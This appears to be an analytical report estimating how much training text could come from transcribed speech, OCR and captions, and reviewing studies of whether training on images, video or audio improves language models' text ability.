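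Conversation is harder to transcribe than reading aloud. In English, the same version of Whisper got 4.0 per cent of words wrong in TED talks, 17.6 per cent in a set of phone calls and 36.4 per cent in meetings recorded with a distant microphone. People make mistakes too, and on 25 varied English recordings, professional transcribers working without software had an error rate only a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's.

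English transcription therefore had little room to improve after 2022, and the larger gains since then have been in other languages. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) tests recent systems on languages for which Whisper had no label, measuring errors in characters instead of words. Whisper large-v3, a later version, had an error rate of 50.3 per cent as downloaded and 13.5 per cent after training on examples of the languages. The rate for IBM's newer Granite Speech 5.0 fell from 62.1 to 22.5 per cent. Simply specifying which language was being spoken helped much less.

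Extra training also helps with dialects. *Advancing STT for Low-Resource Real-World Speech* (2025) reports a word error rate of 17.1 per cent on Swiss German broadcasts for a version of Whisper large-v3 trained on similar broadcasts. A medium-sized Whisper without extra training had a rate of 27.2 per cent. Training the medium model on a different Swiss German collection made it worse at transcribing broadcasts, so the training examples have to resemble the recordings to be transcribed.

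### Cost

Computation is not a serious obstacle. Whisper's large model has 1.55 billion parameters and handles 50 slices of sound and about three text tokens per second of speech. If it used every parameter for each of these, at two operations per parameter, an hour of audio would take at most

2 × 1.55 billion × 53 × 3,600 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴ operations.

Transcribing all 2.5 billion hours of YouTube with Whisper would take about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for training gpt-oss-120b. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's H100 chip at about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision Whisper uses. At a tenth of that speed, one chip would transcribe an hour of audio in six seconds. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, transcription would cost half a cent per hour of audio, or about $12 million for all of YouTube. Downloading and storing the recordings would cost extra.

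### How much text speech would yield

If people talked at three tokens a second through all of the roughly 10 trillion seconds of online video, the transcripts would contain

10 trillion × 3 = 30 trillion tokens,

or 6 per cent of the text on the indexed web.

Music, silence and game sounds reduce this considerably. The earlier estimate of speech on YouTube was 2.3 trillion seconds, about a quarter of the site's running time. *MOSS-Speech* (2025), a paper on a model that listens and talks, suggests a higher share. The model's developers collected about 9 million hours of audio from the internet, and 4 million hours, or 44 per cent, remained after software removed everything but speech. That share is probably too high for YouTube, because the collection included podcasts, which have more talk than the average YouTube video.

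| Material | Length (trillion seconds) | Tokens (trillion) | Compared with text on the indexed web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online video, if all of it were talk | 10 | 30 | 6% |
| YouTube, if 44% is speech | 4 | 12 | 2.3% |
| YouTube, earlier estimate of speech | 2.3 | 7 | 1.4% |
| Podcasts, Epoch AI's 2024 figure | 0.35 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Podcasts, 2026 counts | 0.39 to 0.46 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 0.2 to 0.3% |

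Removing 30 per cent as duplicates, as NVIDIA did with its video collection, would leave about 5 to 8 trillion tokens from YouTube.

Transcribed speech would matter more after filtering only if a larger share of it survived than of web text. Villalobos and colleagues consider 10 to 40 per cent of web text usable, which comes to 51 to 204 trillion tokens. YouTube transcripts would add 2 to 16 per cent to that if all of them were good enough to keep, but the addition would stay between 1 and 2 per cent if filtering removed the same share of transcripts as of web text.

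With training datasets growing 2.7-fold a year, 7 trillion more tokens would delay a shortage of text by about five days, and the full 30 trillion would delay it by three weeks. Still, 7 trillion tokens is a fifth of the largest text dataset any developer has disclosed, so it would be a useful addition for a company that could get it, which for now probably means Google.

Epoch AI's 2024 report illustrates the yield with an example that contains an error. It multiplies 30 million podcast episodes by ten minutes and by three tokens a second, and gives the result as 2.7 billion tokens. The correct answer is

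30 million × 600 × 3 = 54 billion tokens,

Epoch AI's printed figure would be right if the episodes lasted 30 seconds each. At 40 minutes each, they would yield 216 billion tokens. The mistake doesn't affect Epoch AI's conclusions, since even 216 billion tokens is only 0.04 per cent of the indexed web.

### What transcript collections contain

The best-known open collection is YouTube-Commons, made from videos under a Creative Commons licence that allows any reuse with credit (CC BY). The French company Pleias coordinated it, and its announcement, *Releasing Youtube-Commons* (2024), gives the size as 2 million videos and nearly 30 billion words. That averages 15,000 words per video, or about 100 minutes of talk, which is implausible for a typical YouTube video.

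Translations explain much of the excess. According to the documentation of Oumi, a toolkit for training models, a later version has nearly 45 billion words in 22.7 million transcripts, including machine translations of nearly every video into several languages. The documentation gives two totals for the videos, 2.1 million and 3.2 million. If each video has one original transcript of average length, the original speech comes to only 4 to 6 billion words, or 5 to 8 billion tokens. English accounts for 71 per cent of the original transcripts.

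In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe a large collection of openly licensed text that includes YouTube transcripts. They left out YouTube-Commons because of "license laundering", in which someone uploads another person's work under a licence they have no right to grant. Instead, they hand-picked over 2,000 channels that publish original spoken content, and transcribed the videos with Whisper.

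| Collection | Videos or hours | Text | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube-Commons | 2.1 to 3.2 million videos | 45 billion words, mostly translations | CC BY |
| YouTube part of the Common Pile | 1.1 million videos, 470,000 hours | 4.7 billion tokens after filtering | CC BY |
| Newer Pleias collection | 441,206 hours | About 4.8 billion tokens at 3 a second | CC BY and public domain |

The newer Pleias collection, which the dataset page *audio samples* describes, adds recordings from the European Parliament to YouTube-Commons.

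The Common Pile also provides a check on the rate of three tokens a second. Its raw YouTube transcripts take up 21.5 gigabytes. At four bytes per token, that is 5.4 billion tokens from 1.7 billion seconds of video, or 3.2 a second. The channels contained a lot of speech, so the rate for an average video would be much lower.

### Whether transcripts improve a model

The clearest test would compare two language models that differ only in whether their training data included transcripts. Kandpal and colleagues did not run that comparison, but their choice of training data gives a hint. They trained small models on individual sources and used the scores to decide how often to repeat each source in the main run. Favoured sources, such as scientific papers and question-and-answer sites, got six passes. Small sources usually did too, because the team assumed they were good. The YouTube transcripts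 were small but got only one pass, and the team left them out of the final stage of training, which used only sources it considered high-quality. This suggests that the team had a low opinion of the transcripts, but it doesn't show that they were useless. They made up only 0.47 per cent of the training mix, so they could hardly have changed the model's scores much either way.

The best argument for transcripts is that people say things they rarely write down. A mechanic filming a repair explains why a bolt sticks, and an interviewer asks follow-up questions that an article would leave out. The models trained on the Common Pile did poorly on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues cite research that links scores on this test to training text about hobbies, sports and how to do things, which the Common Pile lacked. People talk about these subjects in many YouTube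 videos, so a larger share of transcripts might have improved the models' scores.

Languages with little writing online could gain the most. A language with 1 per cent of YouTube's videos has roughly 11 to 31 million hours. If a quarter of that is speech, it would yield

11 to 31 million × ¼ × 3,600 × 3 ≈ 30 to 84 billion tokens.

A language with 0.01 per cent of the indexed web has about 51 billion tokens of text, so transcripts could more than double its supply. But speech recognisers often perform worst on such languages. At Whisper's 2022 error rate, a Yoruba transcript would be nearly useless. The 2026 results show that extra training can fix much of this problem, but people must first transcribe enough speech by hand.

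Even moderate error rates leave mistakes in many sentences. If errors fall at random, a ten-word sentence has a 66 per cent chance of being error-free at an error rate of 4 per cent, but only a 14 per cent chance at the 17.6 per cent that Whisper reached on phone calls. Many errors are harmless, but a wrong name or number can make a true statement false. Recognition is also weakest on casual conversation, which is what makes transcripts valuable.

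Speech also contains less information per word than most writing. *MOSS-Speech* adds training data generated from good written text to make up for the "low knowledge density" of natural speech. Repetition and half-finished sentences are part of the problem, and editing can remove some of them. *Leveraging Broadcast Media Subtitle Transcripts for Automatic Speech Recognition and Subtitling* (2025) argues that language models make better use of transcripts that read like written text than of verbatim ones. Its speech recogniser produces both a verbatim transcript and a subtitle.

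Some speech is already in the text supply as transcripts. Whisper was trained on recordings that already had transcripts online, and the Common Pile includes the official record of debates in the British Parliament. Transcribing those debates again would introduce errors without adding any new words.

A transcript also leaves out whatever the speaker was pointing at. "Cook it until it looks like this" makes sense in a video, but a language model can't learn from the transcript how the food should look. Lecture transcripts have the same problem when the teacher writes equations on a board without reading them out.

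### Text in pictures and captions written by models

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts pictures of text into text, as Whisper does with speech. When a scanned book has no digital edition, OCR adds human writing that the web count misses. The Common Pile has three large collections of scanned books, which shrank from 218 to 117 gigabytes after filters removed badly recognised and unsuitable text. The remaining text comes to about 29 billion tokens, six times as many as the YouTube transcripts. Kandpal and colleagues made at most one pass over these books in training.

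Images on web pages could supply more text. If 1 per cent of the estimated 68 billion usable images on the indexed web each showed a 500-token page of text, they would contain 340 billion tokens. Many of these images would be screenshots of text that already exists elsewhere.

Captions written by a model differ from transcripts of speech because no person produced the words. They can describe details of a picture that no existing text mentions, but they belong with other model-generated data, as do the translations in YouTube-Commons. Kandpal and colleagues make a similar distinction, accepting Whisper's transcripts of human speech but avoiding text generated by language models. Without that distinction, the supply of text would have no real limit. A captioning model that wrote 50 tokens about each of 10 trillion images would produce 500 trillion tokens, about as many as the whole indexed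 web.

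## Whether training on pictures and sound improves language ability

Suppose a developer has trained a model on a trillion tokens of text and can't find any more. It trains a second model on the same text plus a trillion tokens of images, then measures how well each model predicts new text. If the second model makes smaller errors, the images partly substituted for extra text. If the errors are equal, the images had no effect on the model's language ability, and if they are larger, the images reduced it. Researchers use the term "cross-modal transfer" when training on one kind of data improves a model's performance on another.

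A model trained on images and sound can learn to describe photographs or recognise speech without getting any better at explaining a tax rule. Epoch AI suggests that images, video and audio could triple the supply of training data, but it counts their text-token equivalents as if they were text. Its suggestion therefore depends on whether training on these media also improves language ability.

A fair test keeps the amount of text the same. Replacing half the text with images usually raises the error on text, but that only shows that text is better than images for learning to predict text.

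### Competition and synergy

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran over 250 experiments on models with 8 million to 30 billion parameters. For a model trained on equal amounts of two kinds of data, they describe the error as

joint error = average of the two separate errors − C + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the total number of tokens. C is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms measure how much they compete for the model's limited capacity and training, and both shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Competition turns into synergy when C exceeds the sum of those two terms.

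They fitted the formula to seven pairs of data types. They paired text with each of speech, code and captioned images, and code with each of speech, captioned images and descriptions of molecules. The seventh pair was captioned images and transcribed speech.

For speech and text, the formula put the crossing point that needs the least compute at 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it beat the average of separate speech and text models. (The caption to their graph says that a ratio below 1 means success, but by their definition it should be above 1.) The crossing point doesn't require much speech. If half of its 45 billion tokens are speech, at 50 tokens a second, they come to about 125,000 hours, less than a fifth of the audio that OpenAI used for the first Whisper.

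But the formula describes the average error on both kinds of data. If the error on speech fell by 0.06 and the error on text rose by 0.02, the average would fall by 0.02. That would count as synergy, even though the model had become worse at text.

The published coefficients for text also seem to contain a misprint. For 30 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens, they give an error of 17.6 nats per token, which is higher than the 11.1 from guessing at random from the model's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens.

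Apple's *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) has a similar limitation. Native models learn from text and images together from the start, instead of learning about images after their language training. Apple trained 457 of them, according to *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026). Ten times the computation cuts their average error on captions, illustrated documents and plain text by 10.7 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for GPT-3, an earlier text-only model from OpenAI (the scaling exponents are −0.049 and −0.048). The rates could be this similar even if the images did not improve the models' language ability.

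### Adding pictures to a fixed amount of text

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) made the more direct comparison in *Beyond Language Modeling*. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of web text and others on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of other material. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

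On new text from the same source, the model that had also trained on video without captions did slightly better than the text-only model, while the one that had also trained on captioned images did worse. On a separate collection of notes, which differed more from the training text, every mixture did worse than text alone, though the gap was smallest with video.

Tong and colleagues think that captions cause the harm because their wording differs from ordinary web text. Captions written by a model differed from that text more than captions from the web did, and they raised perplexity more on the separate notes. If this explanation is right, the pictures themselves are nearly harmless, though half a trillion tokens of them would still be a poor substitute for the same amount of text.

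*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from researchers at Meta and Oxford, describes similar tests that added up to 200 billion tokens of other material to 50 billion tokens of text. Training the models to describe images made them slightly worse at language, and training them to generate images made no clear difference. Adding text had a much stronger effect in the other direction, making the models better at both describing and generating images.

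The same team also paired 50 billion tokens of text with 50 billion tokens of images of varying complexity. The table gives the change in text perplexity compared with training on the text alone.

| Images added | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Single plain colours | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video frames | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

Plain colours helped most, although a solid red square contains almost no information about the world. A fall in text error therefore does not prove that a model has learned facts from pictures and applied them to language. Simple images may improve training in some other way. The team's explanation is that the two kinds of data help each other, but complex images also take up capacity that the model needs for text.

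The effect also depends on the model's structure. In runs of 10²¹ operations, Tong and colleagues compared an ordinary model, which uses all its shared parameters for every token, with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. Training on images as well as text lowered the ordinary model's perplexity from 13.6 to 13.3, but raised the mixture-of-experts model's from 12.0 to 12.3.

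Such small differences can be worth a noticeable amount of text. Perplexities of 13.6 and 13.3 correspond to errors of 2.610 and 2.588 nats, a fall of 0.9 per cent. At GPT-3's rate of improvement, a text-only model would need

(2.610 ÷ 2.588)^(1 ÷ 0.048) ≈ 1.2 times the computation

to do as well. If data grows with the square root of computation, that means about 9 per cent more text. By the same calculation, the images cost the mixture-of-experts model the equivalent of about 10 per cent of its text.

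### The most favourable measurement

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*. They trained mixture-of-experts models on 250 billion tokens of text, with up to 75 billion tokens from captioned images and illustrated documents. They estimated how much computation a mixed model needs to match the text error of a text-only model. "Text computation" in the table is the part of that computation spent on text tokens.

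| Multimodal tokens per text token | Text computation needed | Total computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8% less | 4.7% more |
| 0.2 | 8.5% less | 9.8% more |
| 0.3 | 10.1% less | 16.9% more |

A developer short of computing power should therefore leave the images out if text is all that matters, but a developer short of text might gain from them. The amount of text saved depends on whether the developer also shrinks the model. If the model stays the same size, the last row implies that it needs 10.1 per cent less text, although Wu and colleagues warn that their result doesn't guarantee this. If the developer shrinks the model too, dividing the saving between model size and text as their fitted curves suggest, it needs only about 3.7 per cent less text. If multimodal tokens were as good as text, the saving would be 23 per cent.

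Training datasets are growing 2.7-fold a year, so a saving of 3.7 to 10.1 per cent would delay a shortage of text by two to six weeks. Adding many more images might not extend the delay much, because the benefit was already levelling off. The first step in the table saved 4.8 percentage points of text computation, the second 3.7 and the third 1.6.

Part of the benefit may come from text rather than pictures. The multimodal tokens include the words of the captions and documents, so the mixed models are also trained on more text.

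### Turning a transfer effect into text

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, provide a formula that converts transfer directly into text tokens. They ran 268 experiments on mixture-of-experts models with 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters, using up to 150 billion tokens of text, captioned images and audio. If images are the only other material, the text has the effect of

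effective text = text tokens × e^(v × h),

where h is the share of image tokens in the training mix and v is a measured transfer coefficient. A positive v means that images help with text, and a negative one means that they interfere.

Their estimate of v is −0.558. For a trillion tokens of text and 100 billion of images, h is 1/11, so

1 trillion × e^(−0.558 ÷ 11) ≈ 951 billion tokens.

Adding the images is like losing 49 billion tokens of text. Khandelwal and colleagues give 50.7 billion because they use a simpler approximation.

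The full formula includes a second penalty because images also take up some of the model's capacity. In this example, they reduce its effective size by about 4 per cent. If model size and data contribute equally to the error, the two penalties together have the same effect as losing about 88 billion tokens of text.

The result depends heavily on v, which changes when the team fits the formula to different sets of runs. The table leaves out the effect on model size.

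| Material added | Runs used for the fit | v | Effect of 100 billion tokens on a trillion of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | All | −0.558 | Like losing 49 billion |
| Images | All but the largest models | −0.277 | Like losing 25 billion |
| Images | Two smallest model sizes | −0.037 | Like losing 3 billion |
| Audio | All | +0.146 | Like gaining 13 billion |
| Audio | Average of four fits, each omitting one size | +0.009 | Like gaining 1 billion |

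The third row is the least reliable because its fit predicted the largest models' errors poorly. The main estimate is also weak, since removing transfer barely changes the formula's typical error and raises its worst error only from 2.16 to 2.61 per cent. The results are therefore about as consistent with slight interference from images as with no transfer.

For audio, the uncertainty is much larger than the effect. In the last row, the range within one standard deviation of the average runs from a loss of 32 billion text tokens to a gain of 35 billion. These runs used at most 25 billion audio tokens, or about 174,000 hours at 40 tokens a second. They neither confirm nor rule out the synergy that Aghajanyan and colleagues found between speech and text, partly because that result was an average over both.

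The same experiments also allow a direct comparison, with no fitted coefficient. Some models trained on 25 billion different image tokens, while others trained on the same 5 billion five times. The two groups had almost the same text error. If models used facts learned from pictures to predict text, five times as many different pictures should have lowered that error more.

Another way to do the calculation is to assume an effect and apply it to all the world's images and video, which come to 440 trillion tokens at Epoch AI's central rate. The delays below are again based on 2.7-fold growth a year and on the size of the gain relative to the 510 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web.

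| Text tokens that one image or video token is worth | Extra text (trillion tokens) | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 7 to 8 months |
| 0.1 | 44 | 1 month |
| 0.01 | 4.4 | 3 days |
| Zero or less | None | None |

These experiments did not use Epoch AI's rate of 22 tokens per image, however. Tong and colleagues used 256. If the benefit per token stayed the same, using 256 would add the equivalent of about 12 times as much text, but the developer would also have to process about 12 times as many tokens.

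### How much visual data a larger model needs

Developers who train on images also need to know how quickly their demand for data will grow. Each study below estimates the exponent by which the best number of tokens rises with computation. An exponent of 0.5 means that 100 times the computation requires 10 times the tokens, while 0.63 means about 18 times.

| Study | Exponent for text | Exponent for visual data |
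|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, ordinary models | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wu and colleagues | About 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.38 |

Tong and colleagues conclude that vision needs more data per parameter than language. For ordinary models, the ratio of visual data to text would have to grow 14-fold between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters, and 51-fold by a trillion. At that rate, large models would use up the stock of images and video much faster than the stock of text. The other two studies don't support such a large difference. All three encoded images differently, and Khandelwal and colleagues expect their coefficients to change with the tokenizer, so the 51-fold figure is a long extrapolation from one design.

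Repeating images may also be less useful than the earlier estimate of the effective stock assumed. Khandelwal and colleagues calculate that training on the same images any number of times is worth at most as much as training once on twice as many different images. For audio, the limit is about 2.8 times as much. With a limit of two instead of five, the effective stock of images and video would fall from 200–700 trillion tokens to 80–280 trillion. In Google's WebLI-100B experiment, ten passes were useful on standard tests, but those models only matched pictures with captions, while Khandelwal and colleagues' models also had to generate images.

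### What video might teach that text does not

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who worked with Tong and colleagues, has long argued that text is too thin a record of the world. In 2024 he compared the text used to train a language model, about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, with what a four-year-old has seen. He assumed 16,000 waking hours and 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerves:

16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

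or more than 50 times the text. In later talks he used 2 megabytes a second and a larger text dataset, which makes the two totals about equal.

Bytes are a poor measure of what a child learns, because one moment's view is nearly the same as the next. Measured in bytes, half an hour of YouTube uploads matches what a child takes in over four years. LeCun answers that repetition is useful, since a system can learn by prediction only if its surroundings are partly predictable. His argument may explain how learning from video could work, but it doesn't show how much of that learning would carry over to language.

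A stronger objection is that children who are blind from birth learn to speak fluently. In 1985 the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind child who used even "look" and "see" sensibly. Blind children, like sighted children, learn language from far fewer words than a language model reads, so sight can't be what makes children such efficient learners. A defender of LeCun's argument can reply that blind children still touch, hear and move through the world, but recorded video doesn't let a model touch or move anything either.

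Video can clearly teach models to make physical predictions. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a model released in 2025, on more than a million hours of video by having it predict hidden parts of each scene. After a further 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects. Tong and colleagues found that video also helps with navigation, where a model predicts what a robot will see after a given movement. Replacing half of 100 billion tokens of navigation data with ordinary video improved the model's planning. In another test, increasing navigation data beyond 1 per cent of training improved performance little.

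Video generators can also solve some problems they weren't specifically trained for. Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2025 that Veo 3 could solve simple mazes by generating a video of the solution. In all these cases, though, the model receives images and its success depends on predicting images, so none of them shows that training a language model on the same footage would improve its writing or its reasoning in words.

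The best evidence that training on images improves language ability comes from spatial puzzles written entirely in words. Wu and colleagues found that models trained on images did better on these puzzles, though scores across 16 text tests as a whole stayed about the same. Training on images may therefore help with text about shape and position, but such text is probably too rare to change the average error much. Images could still be more useful than the average suggests to a developer who cares about those subjects.

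Much of what people write about can't be seen. A film of a trial shows the judge and the witnesses, but the legal argument is in what they say, and a transcript captures that for far less computation. At one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame, an hour of video takes

3,600 × 256 ≈ 920,000 tokens,

about 85 times as many as a transcript at three tokens a second. The cost would matter less to a developer with spare computation and no new text. But that developer could also spend the computation on a larger model or another pass over its text, so video would have to do better than those.

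Paired text and images may be more useful for training than the same material unpaired. Ma and Narayanan tested this by training small models to read one row of digits from an image and another from a recording. For one position, the right answer was the last digit of the sum of the image's digit and the recording's digit, so the models needed both. They learned to answer for that position only from matched pairs, and it took about 2,900 pairs. Extra unmatched images or recordings never helped with that position, but they did help with digits that appeared in only the image or only the recording.

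If the same holds for large models, they could learn things from a narrated repair video that they can't learn from any amount of silent road footage or uncaptioned phone pictures. But matched pairs may not help a model that is given only text. When Ma and Narayanan tested their models with only the image or only the sound, training on a larger share of matched pairs did not change the error on digits that appeared in just one of the two, and slightly raised the error on a digit that appeared in both.
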